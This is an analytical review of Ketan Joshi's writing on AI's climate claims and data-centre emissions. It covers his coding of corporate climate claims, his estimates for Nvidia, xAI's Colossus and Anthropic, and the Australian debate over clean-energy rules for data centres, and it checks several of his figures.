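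Joshi defined a climate claim as a public statement by an institution that an AI technology will materially reduce net greenhouse gas emissions. In September and October 2025 he collected 154 such claims from eight sources. Two of the sources were chapters of *Energy and AI*, a 2025 report by the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy. Four came from Microsoft: a sustainability report, a web page, a 2023 "playbook" and a comment piece in the journal *Nature*. The other two were Google's 2025 environmental report and a paper by the economist Nicholas Stern and colleagues.

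He coded each claim by the type of AI and by the strongest evidence it cited. He classed 150 claims, or 97%, as being about traditional AI. Only four concerned consumer generative AI, meaning general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, and all four came from Microsoft's playbook. One was that GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, helps developers write code up to 55% faster, which is about coding speed rather than emissions.

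Of the claims, 26% cited a published academic paper, 29% cited a company's report or website, 8% cited news media, institutions, campaign groups or unpublished papers, and 36% cited no evidence.

Some of the references were poor. The IEA had written that AI tools could avoid up to 50% of the material waste in construction, but it cited the website of a cost estimation company, which offered no evidence. It also credited AI with a 5% fuel saving across a cruise company's fleet, citing a maritime website that named no human authors. Google had said that its solar mapping tool would help its partners avoid 6 million tonnes of emissions. Its footnotes showed that this figure counted all the emissions avoided by the rooftop panels, including panels that people would have installed without the tool.

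### Testing the inferences

The headline figure in the press release was that 74% of the claims were "unproven", meaning that they did not cite an academic paper. Such claims may still be true, whether they rest on a company's own measurements of its fuel savings or give no reference at all. The 26% that did cite a paper are not necessarily proven either, because Joshi recorded whether a claim cited a paper, not whether the paper supported it. The 36% with no evidence at all is the more telling figure, because a company that uses such claims to defend its rising emissions ought to be able to support them.

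The 97% figure depends partly on how Joshi defined his categories. He counted "narrow" generative AI as traditional AI because it operates on a much smaller scale than ChatGPT. This included programs that propose new chemical structures and a chatbot trained only on reports by the UN's climate science panel. That choice is sensible for a study of energy use, but it means the figure can't show that generative techniques are useless for the climate. Joshi also counted another 17 claims as traditional because, although they were too vague to assign to a type, none involved consumer generative AI.

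He also counted claims rather than tonnes of emissions. One successful use of AI in power grids could save more emissions than a hundred minor uses, so a count of 150 claims against four doesn't show how the benefits divide. Half of the sources came from one company. The sample ended in October 2025 and left out many possible sources, such as studies of how people use chatbots at work. Joshi found no case in which a consumer generative tool had led to substantial, verifiable cuts. That is a fair description of these eight sources, but it doesn't show that no such case exists. His spreadsheet is public, so anyone who disagrees with how he coded a claim can recode it.

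Joshi's argument for separating the two kinds of AI is stronger than his statistics and doesn't depend on them. If a grid operator can forecast wind without a chatbot, the benefits of wind forecasting don't justify the chatbot's emissions. Joshi compares the companies to a seller of private jets who calls the product "transport" and takes credit for bicycles. He also quotes David Rolnick, a computer scientist who co-founded Climate Change AI, who wrote on social media that energy-hungry systems such as ChatGPT are mostly not the ones that help the climate, and that society can have the helpful ones without them.

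A defender of the companies could reply that chatbots and forecasting models share chips, engineers and research, so money spent on chatbots may also improve forecasting. General-purpose models might also take over tasks that now need a specialised program. Joshi's study doesn't test either possibility. He boycotts generative tools, which is consistent with his views but probably makes him less likely to find a good use for one.

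### The case that AI can cut emissions

The IEA has made the best-known case, comparing the emissions of data centres with what AI could save in energy, industry, transport and buildings. In a presentation that Joshi quotes, the agency said the potential reductions "far outweigh" the direct emissions, even allowing for rebound effects, in which savings lead people to use more. It added that governments and companies would first have to create the circumstances for widespread use.

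Stern and colleagues also found a net benefit, which Joshi gives as a 36% cut by 2035 in the emissions they measured, compared with business as usual. Amy Luers, a sustainability director at Microsoft, cited both studies in the Nature comment to argue that AI would speed up climate action.

Joshi's count doesn't refute this case, because he excluded the modelling. He argues that his findings cast doubt on the models, since many of them rely on the same examples. That is a reason to check the models, but he didn't trace which weak references affected which results. His conclusion that the claim of a net benefit "lacks any credible basis" is therefore stronger than his evidence supports. Stern's paper is a published academic study, so a claim that cites it has the strongest kind of evidence in Joshi's scheme.

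Joshi's better answer to the models is that they estimate what AI could save if many industries adopted it well, while data centres are already using electricity. Even if the IEA is right about the potential savings, most of them would come from applications that Joshi would call traditional. Governments could support those applications and still restrict the growth of generative AI.

### The Nvidia report

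In September 2026 Joshi reported on Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that train and run AI models. A consortium of eight campaign groups published the report, and Greenpeace was among his partners. In his summary, *NVIDIA'S AI Climate hoax* (2026), Joshi writes that the company's supply chain emissions have grown by 725% since 2020, and that it doesn't disclose the emissions from the use of its products. His own estimate of those emissions for 2025, which he calls conservative, is level with the emissions of Russia's state-owned coal company. Euronews used that comparison in its headline, *Nvidia chip use pollutes as much as a Russian coal giant* (2026).

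The Nvidia report has a similar title to the February study but a different main method. It estimates the company's emissions, whereas the February study sorted written claims and made no emissions estimates of its own. The report then disputes the company's claims that there is a "consensus" about AI's net benefit and that efficiency and flexible demand can deal with the impact. Such an estimate depends on how many chips are running, how heavily they are used and how clean their electricity is, so its assumptions matter more than the comparison with coal.

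Nvidia didn't respond before the deadline, according to Joshi, but in a blog post for New York's Climate Week it cited a calculation that full adoption of AI applications would save nearly 4.5% of the energy that industry, transport and buildings will otherwise need in 2035. The calculation draws on the IEA's *Energy and AI*, whose references Joshi had criticised in February. Because it assumes full adoption, the figure is closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

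Joshi's estimate for Nvidia also overlaps with the emissions of its customers, including the companies in his dataset. Their scope 2 emissions already include those from the electricity that Nvidia's chips use in their data centres. This overlap is normal because companies are supposed to report emissions from the use of their products under scope 3, and Nvidia should disclose its share. But adding Nvidia's total to Microsoft's and Google's would count some of the same emissions twice.

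## Data centres, fossil fuels and local opposition, 2026

In 2026, Joshi mainly argues that companies are building data centres so fast that new gas plants supply much of their power, which is making AI a major polluting industry. He introduced this argument early in the year by comparing two of Elon Musk's businesses. Tesla publishes an estimate of the emissions its products avoid, while Musk's AI company xAI, now part of SpaceX, burns gas on site to run its Colossus data centres around Memphis, Tennessee.

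In *Musk's fossil data centres are undoing Tesla's climate benefit*, Joshi and an unnamed analyst estimated that the completed sites would have 86 gas turbines and emit 11.3 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent a year. The turbines already running emitted 5.1 million. Tesla says its cars, batteries and solar panels avoided 32 million tonnes in 2024, so the completed data centres would cancel about 35% of that. For 2023, Tesla claimed 20 million tonnes, but the analytics firm Greenly thought 10.2 to 13.4 million more likely. Joshi concluded that the data centres would "more than undo" the 2023 benefit, which is true only near the bottom of Greenly's range. His title also overstates the effect at the time, since the turbines then running cancelled about 16% of Tesla's 2024 figure.

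### The November briefing

On 11 November 2026, during the COP31 climate summit, Joshi published *State of AI Climate Impact 2026*, a briefing that brings together evidence on the whole industry. He reports that selected large US data centre projects are getting 70% of their power from fossil fuels, 15% from a partly fossil grid and 15% from renewables. Amazon is seeking 64% fossil power for its new projects. These figures cover only big new projects, many of which are building their own gas plants because grid connections are slow. The average data centre still runs on its local grid's power mix.

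The briefing also covers the queue of power plants waiting for a US grid connection, where fossil fuels' share rose from 26% in August 2024 to 51% in August 2026. The shares are based on the electricity the plants could generate rather than their capacity in megawatts. Joshi says that proposed gas plants tripled, which is consistent with these figures, because tripling fossil generation while the rest of the queue stayed the same would raise its share by about this much. He attributes the increase to data centres, although other customers will also use some of that power.

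Developers abandon many of the projects in such queues, and many of the gas plants planned for data centres' own use. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counts 177 gigawatts (GW) of these plants. According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, satellite images show land clearing or construction at only about a fifth of the US projects. The IEA expects 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas to power data centres worldwide by 2030, less than a sixth of what developers have announced. This forecast excludes gas plants built for the grid.

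### Present emissions and forecasts for 2035

Joshi writes that AI may already emit more over its life cycle than international aviation, which emits roughly 500 to 600 million tonnes a year. The IEA's figures imply that generating electricity for all data centres, including those not used for AI, emits only about 175 million tonnes. An estimate for AI would have to include much more, such as making the chips and buildings, to exceed aviation's emissions. Kolasi and Damiani (2026), in *The Global Energy and Emissions Footprint of AI Diffusion*, put AI at 1.2% of global greenhouse gas emissions, or around 650 million tonnes, and say this is more than five times what others have reported. Estimates for data centres around 2020 also vary widely, from 38 to 330 million tonnes depending on what they count, according to *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026).

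The IEA expects data centres' electricity use to rise from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 950 in 2030. It expects their emissions to double to about 350 million tonnes in 2035, or 2% of the power sector's total. In *The growth the AI industry wants is disastrous for climate change*, the computer scientist Wim Vanderbauwhede took the IEA's growth scenarios, added the emissions from manufacturing servers and building data centres, and estimated between 350 and 1,250 million tonnes for 2035. He assumed that companies replace servers every three years, which he considers conservative. In his worst case, manufacturing and construction contribute about as much to emissions as electricity use does.

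The IEA's central forecast would leave data centres below aviation's present emissions, while Vanderbauwhede's highest would take them to about twice that level. Joshi says AI will dwarf aviation and shipping if present trends continue, which would be true only if emissions came close to the highest forecast. He also writes that unregulated growth would emit more in 2035 alone than electric vehicles are expected to avoid in the preceding ten years. This is hard to believe, because ten years of Tesla's claimed saving of 32 million tonnes a year comes to 320 million, nearly the IEA's forecast for all data centres in 2035, and Tesla makes only a minority of the world's electric cars.

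His argument about gas itself is more durable. The IEA's figures imply that data centres now cause about 0.36 tonnes of emissions per MWh, and a good gas plant emits about 0.4, so switching to gas makes little difference at first. But *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) describes AI's future emissions as depending on how fast demand grows and how fast grids get cleaner. A data centre with its own gas plant doesn't benefit as the grid gets cleaner, and the plant may run for decades.

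### The case against Anthropic

Joshi directs much of his anger at Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, because it has a reputation as the responsible AI company. He says it has never published figures on its energy use or emissions, whereas Google, Microsoft and Meta publish theirs. In a July 2025 paper, Anthropic urged the US government to set targets for new gas power, though it also asked for more solar and nuclear.

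In May 2026 the public learned that Anthropic was leasing computing capacity at Colossus. In *Why Anthropic’s ultra-dirty deal shouldn’t surprise you at all*, Joshi pointed out that customers who had left ChatGPT for Claude on principle would now be using one of America's most notorious data centres. Climate Power's *Anthropic Is Now a Worse-Polluting Data Center Company Than Elon Musk* (2026) puts Anthropic's payments to SpaceX at $1.25 billion a month. Joshi also repeats an analyst's estimate that Colossus serves half of Claude's queries. The estimate is based on the payments, which are not a reliable measure of Colossus's share of queries because Anthropic could also use the computers to train models.

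Joshi's briefing estimates that Anthropic's planned data centres could emit nearly 20 million tonnes a year. Better Data Center Project, which analysed all the company's computing commitments and included grid power, estimated 32 million tonnes for 2028. Anthropic could resolve much of the discrepancy by publishing its own figures.

Anthropic's published commitments mostly concern electricity bills. In *Covering electricity price increases* (February 2026), it promised to cover the price increases that its data centres cause for consumers, pay for the grid upgrades the centres need, and try to bring enough new generation online to match their use. According to TechBriefly's *Anthropic commits to 100% funding for AI-driven grid upgrades* (2026), these commitments apply directly to data centres that Anthropic develops with partners, so they don't cover the capacity it leases in Memphis. Asked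 about Memphis, a spokesperson told Fortune (*AI giants are quiet on climate in sign of post-ESG Wall Street*, 2026) that the company was talking to residents and officials there, including the mayor.

New gas plants would satisfy the February promise just as well as wind farms would. In October, in commitments that Joshi quotes, Anthropic said much of its new power would come from natural gas because gas is quick to build, adjustable and abundant near its sites. It said it was also considering renewables and would invest in carbon removal to "help address emissions". Collins (2026) reported in *Anthropic says it will be burning lots of natural gas* that the company's filing for a stock market listing disclosed financial risks from its reliance on fossil fuels. Joshi is right that none of this limits Anthropic's emissions, but shielding neighbours from higher bills is still worth something,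 and he gives the company no credit for it.

### How much 1.7 gigawatts of gas would emit

The briefing cites a $3.4 billion order for 1.7 GW of gas-fired generators from the Texas company OnePWR. Joshi says the generators would emit about 6 million tonnes a year. He dates the deal to November, while Yoder (2026), in *Even the 'good guys' of AI are locking in fossil fuels*, dates it to September.

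Generators with 1.7 GW of capacity would produce about 14.9 million MWh if they ran at full power for all 8,760 hours of a year. Dividing 6 million tonnes by that gives 0.4 tonnes per MWh, which is what a fairly efficient gas plant emits. Joshi's figure therefore implies that the generators run at full power almost constantly, unless they are less efficient than that. At 0.5 tonnes per MWh, they would emit 6 million tonnes by running at about 80% of capacity.

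In practice the generators will probably run below full capacity. The IEA calculates that a data centre relying on its own gas plant needs 30 to 70% more generating capacity than its demand, to cover breakdowns and swings in use. On that basis, 1.7 GW of generators would serve 1.0 to 1.3 GW of demand and run at an average of 59 to 77% of capacity. At 0.4 tonnes per MWh, they would emit 3.5 to 4.6 million tonnes a year. They would emit 3 million at half capacity, and much less if they were mainly a backup for the grid. Joshi's figure of 6 million tonnes, which he presents as what the purchase "would emit", is a reasonable upper estimate for emissions at the generators, though methane leaks from gas wells and pipelines would add to the total.

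### His refusal to use generative AI

Joshi refuses to use generative AI. He accepts that a single query uses little energy, so his refusal makes most sense as a way of withholding money and approval from the industry. This also explains his annoyance with the QuitGPT campaign, which urged people to leave ChatGPT over OpenAI's military work and often recommended paying for Claude instead. He thought this only moved customers from one polluter to another.

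He is less persuasive about people who do use the tools. In August he suggested that many climate professionals of his generation defend data centres because they have become addicted to chatbots, though he called this only a fraction of the explanation. He offered no evidence for the claim, and people who find a tool useful may weigh its harms differently than he does.

### The infrasound dispute

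In spring 2026 Joshi returned to his first subject, wind turbine syndrome, because of an argument about data centres. Benn Jordan, a YouTuber who specialises in sound, had published a popular video warning that infrasound from data centres makes people ill. He had measured infrasound at xAI's data centre, an oil field and a cryptocurrency mine. He had also played infrasound to volunteers in what he described as a double-blind test, and reported that they could tell when it was on. Even if the test was valid, being able to detect infrasound does not show that it makes people ill.

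On 19 April Andy Masley replied to Benn Jordan in a piece that Joshi estimated at 20,000 words. Joshi had criticised Masley the year before over the energy use of single prompts. In *Contra Benn Jordan, data center (and all) sub-audible infrasound issues are fake*, Masley (2026) argued that the best evidence shows no harm from infrasound people can't hear, and that each study Jordan relied on either contradicted Jordan's claims or had hopeless methods. He accepted that audible noise from data centres is a real problem.

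Joshi joined in on 1 May. He found no errors in Masley's references and agreed that Jordan had cited studies carelessly and should have run his experiment with scientists. He also thought the video might itself cause symptoms through the nocebo effect. But he criticised Masley for citing Chapman and Crichton's work on wind turbine syndrome while leaving out their conclusion that fair procedures and benefit sharing reduce opposition and anxiety. Joshi thought this excused developers, because Masley explained people's fears without asking why they were so angry.

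The criticism is fair if Masley meant to explain the opposition to data centres, but he mainly asked whether infrasound harms people, which he could answer without discussing developers. Joshi concedes that Masley mentions some bad projects. He also admits that formal objections to data centres hardly ever mention infrasound, which makes infrasound a weak test of his theory that anger at developers produces health fears. Masley last revised his article on 29 April, before Joshi's appeared, so it responds to Jordan's rebuttals but not to Joshi.

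Masley considers fears about infrasound from data centres unfounded. He also denies that data centres seriously harm water supplies, greatly heat their surroundings or have an outsized effect on national electricity prices. According to Joshi, Masley wants governments to treat them like other heavy industry and prefers renewable energy requirements to bans on construction. Masley presents their emissions as a share of the world total, and Joshi objects that climate deniers use the same trick to excuse individual countries. A small share is a good reason not to panic about AI, but a government can't decide whether to approve a particular gas plant on that basis.

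Scientists also disagree about whether data centre growth will significantly slow the move away from fossil fuels. In a survey for the climate news site Heatmap, reported by Zetilin, 47% thought it would. More than 62% of the physical scientists thought it wasn't doing so, compared with a third of the social scientists.

### Whether data centres can be reformed

Joshi thinks benefit sharing could at least partly repair wind development but probably can't repair the current data centre boom. He argues that companies are building too many large data centres too quickly for careful consultation, and that governments fast-track projects because they believe they are in an AI race. Climate groups in Minnesota pushed for a clean energy requirement, but the best they could get was one that starts in 2040.

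Joshi could have made more of another difference between wind farms and gas-powered data centres, which is how far their harm reaches. Most of the harm from a wind farm falls on its neighbours, so paying them can make up for it. A gas-powered data centre also harms people far away, who get nothing from a payment to the nearest town. Williamson (2026) reports in *EPBC fields tsunami of submissions on renewables-backed data centre* that an Australian data centre project backed by solar, wind and batteries drew 481 submissions after a campaign against its equally large gas plans.

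The rest of Joshi's argument is assumption, mainly about motives. He writes that technology companies will never compromise as wind companies did, because they are driven by hype and hostile to ordinary people. But he also blames profit-seeking for the wind industry's early failures, and he says the industry improved after a backlash. In his article on Colossus, he says that nothing inherent in "a building full of computers" causes the pollution and that companies choose to build this way. If so, regulation or public anger could make them choose differently.

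Chris Crosby, head of Compass Datacenters, says this is already happening. He told the former US energy regulator Allison Clements on her podcast that all the local concerns people raise are justifiable. He said his company now holds sessions with residents while it is still assessing a site, offers to pay for things a town needs before tax revenue arrives, and has joined competitors in setting standards. One of those competitors, Vantage, runs the Virginia data centre that Joshi uses as an example of terrible noise. When Clements told him that small towns say they lack the resources to challenge such companies, Crosby conceded that they had no reason to believe him, since he was self-serving, and asked them to look at what his company does. As evidence, his account carries about as much weight as the wind developer's story that convinced Joshi of benefit sharing.

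David Roberts's energy podcast Volts has aired a more hopeful view, that well-built data centres can help the grid. According to the IEA, a grid with spare capacity can spread its fixed costs over more electricity sales, which may lower prices. The IEA also says data centres may have 20 to 25 GW of batteries by 2030 and could cut their use at peak times in return for a faster connection.

Joshi answers that data centres rarely reduce their demand temporarily. Australia's grid operator assumes no such reductions in its forecasts, and only 20% of data centres in Victoria and 16% in New South Wales have registered to provide them. Incentives are weak at present, so more might take part if they were stronger. His stronger objection is that a data centre that cuts its use for a few hours still adds to demand for the rest of the year, and the climate benefits only if clean power meets that demand.

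### Australia's rules for data centres

The Australian government announced in March 2026 that it expected data centres to secure "new and additional" clean energy. On 3 August, Joshi warned in *Why data centre greenwashing is about to explode* (2026) that the industry would find loopholes in the definitions of those words. Within days, the Australian Energy Market Commission, which sets the energy market's rules, published advice recommending that data centres buy renewable certificates, at first from existing wind and solar farms and later from "new" ones.

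Joshi (2026), in *How Australia’s data centre lobby is winning its fight to freely pollute*, found that the commission hadn't defined "new". The commission would also count projects that already had government support contracts as additional. A data centre could therefore meet the rule without causing anyone to build a new project. The commission had considered requiring long-term power purchase agreements with new projects, but data centre companies said these would raise costs and slow construction. Joshi concluded that the lobby had blocked the stronger rule. The commission's account makes that plausible but doesn't establish that the industry's objections were the only reason.

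Joshi is mistaken that data centres can help meet the national target of 82% renewable electricity by 2030 only by building significantly more renewable energy than they use. He was replying to Chris Bowen, the energy minister, who had called data centres "a pathway to delivery" of the target. Suppose a grid uses 100 units of electricity, 78 of them renewable. If data centres add 10 units of demand and 10 of new renewable supply, the renewable share rises from 78% to 80%. Matching their own use therefore helps with the target, but it doesn't cut emissions, because the grid still gets 22 units from coal and gas. Joshi is right that a percentage target hides this.

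Bowen's claim therefore depended on a strict rule, but politicians soon moved away from one. In July the federal government and most states had supported making large data centres pay for additional renewable generation, according to Renew Economy's commentary *Don’t let the data centre gold rush become an excuse to pollute*, which welcomed the boom on those terms. By the end of August, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had backed down. The Point's *AI data centres are about to become Australia’s newest gas-backed polluters* (2026) described how national and state leaders retreated from clean energy rules, which Queensland had opposed.

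Joshi also has a professional stake in this dispute. He says in Cheek Media's *Bringing shame back to fight big tech’s climate arrogance* that Greenpeace Australia Pacific commissioned him to write a report on Australia's data centres. In November the Climate Council, another campaign group, worked with the Carbon Zero Initiative to estimate the emissions that weak rules could allow. According to Environment News Australia's *Data Centres Threaten Australia's Clean Energy Shift* (2026), the largest proposed data centres could add 39.7 million tonnes of emissions a year by 2035 unless their owners match the centres' power demand with new renewables and storage.
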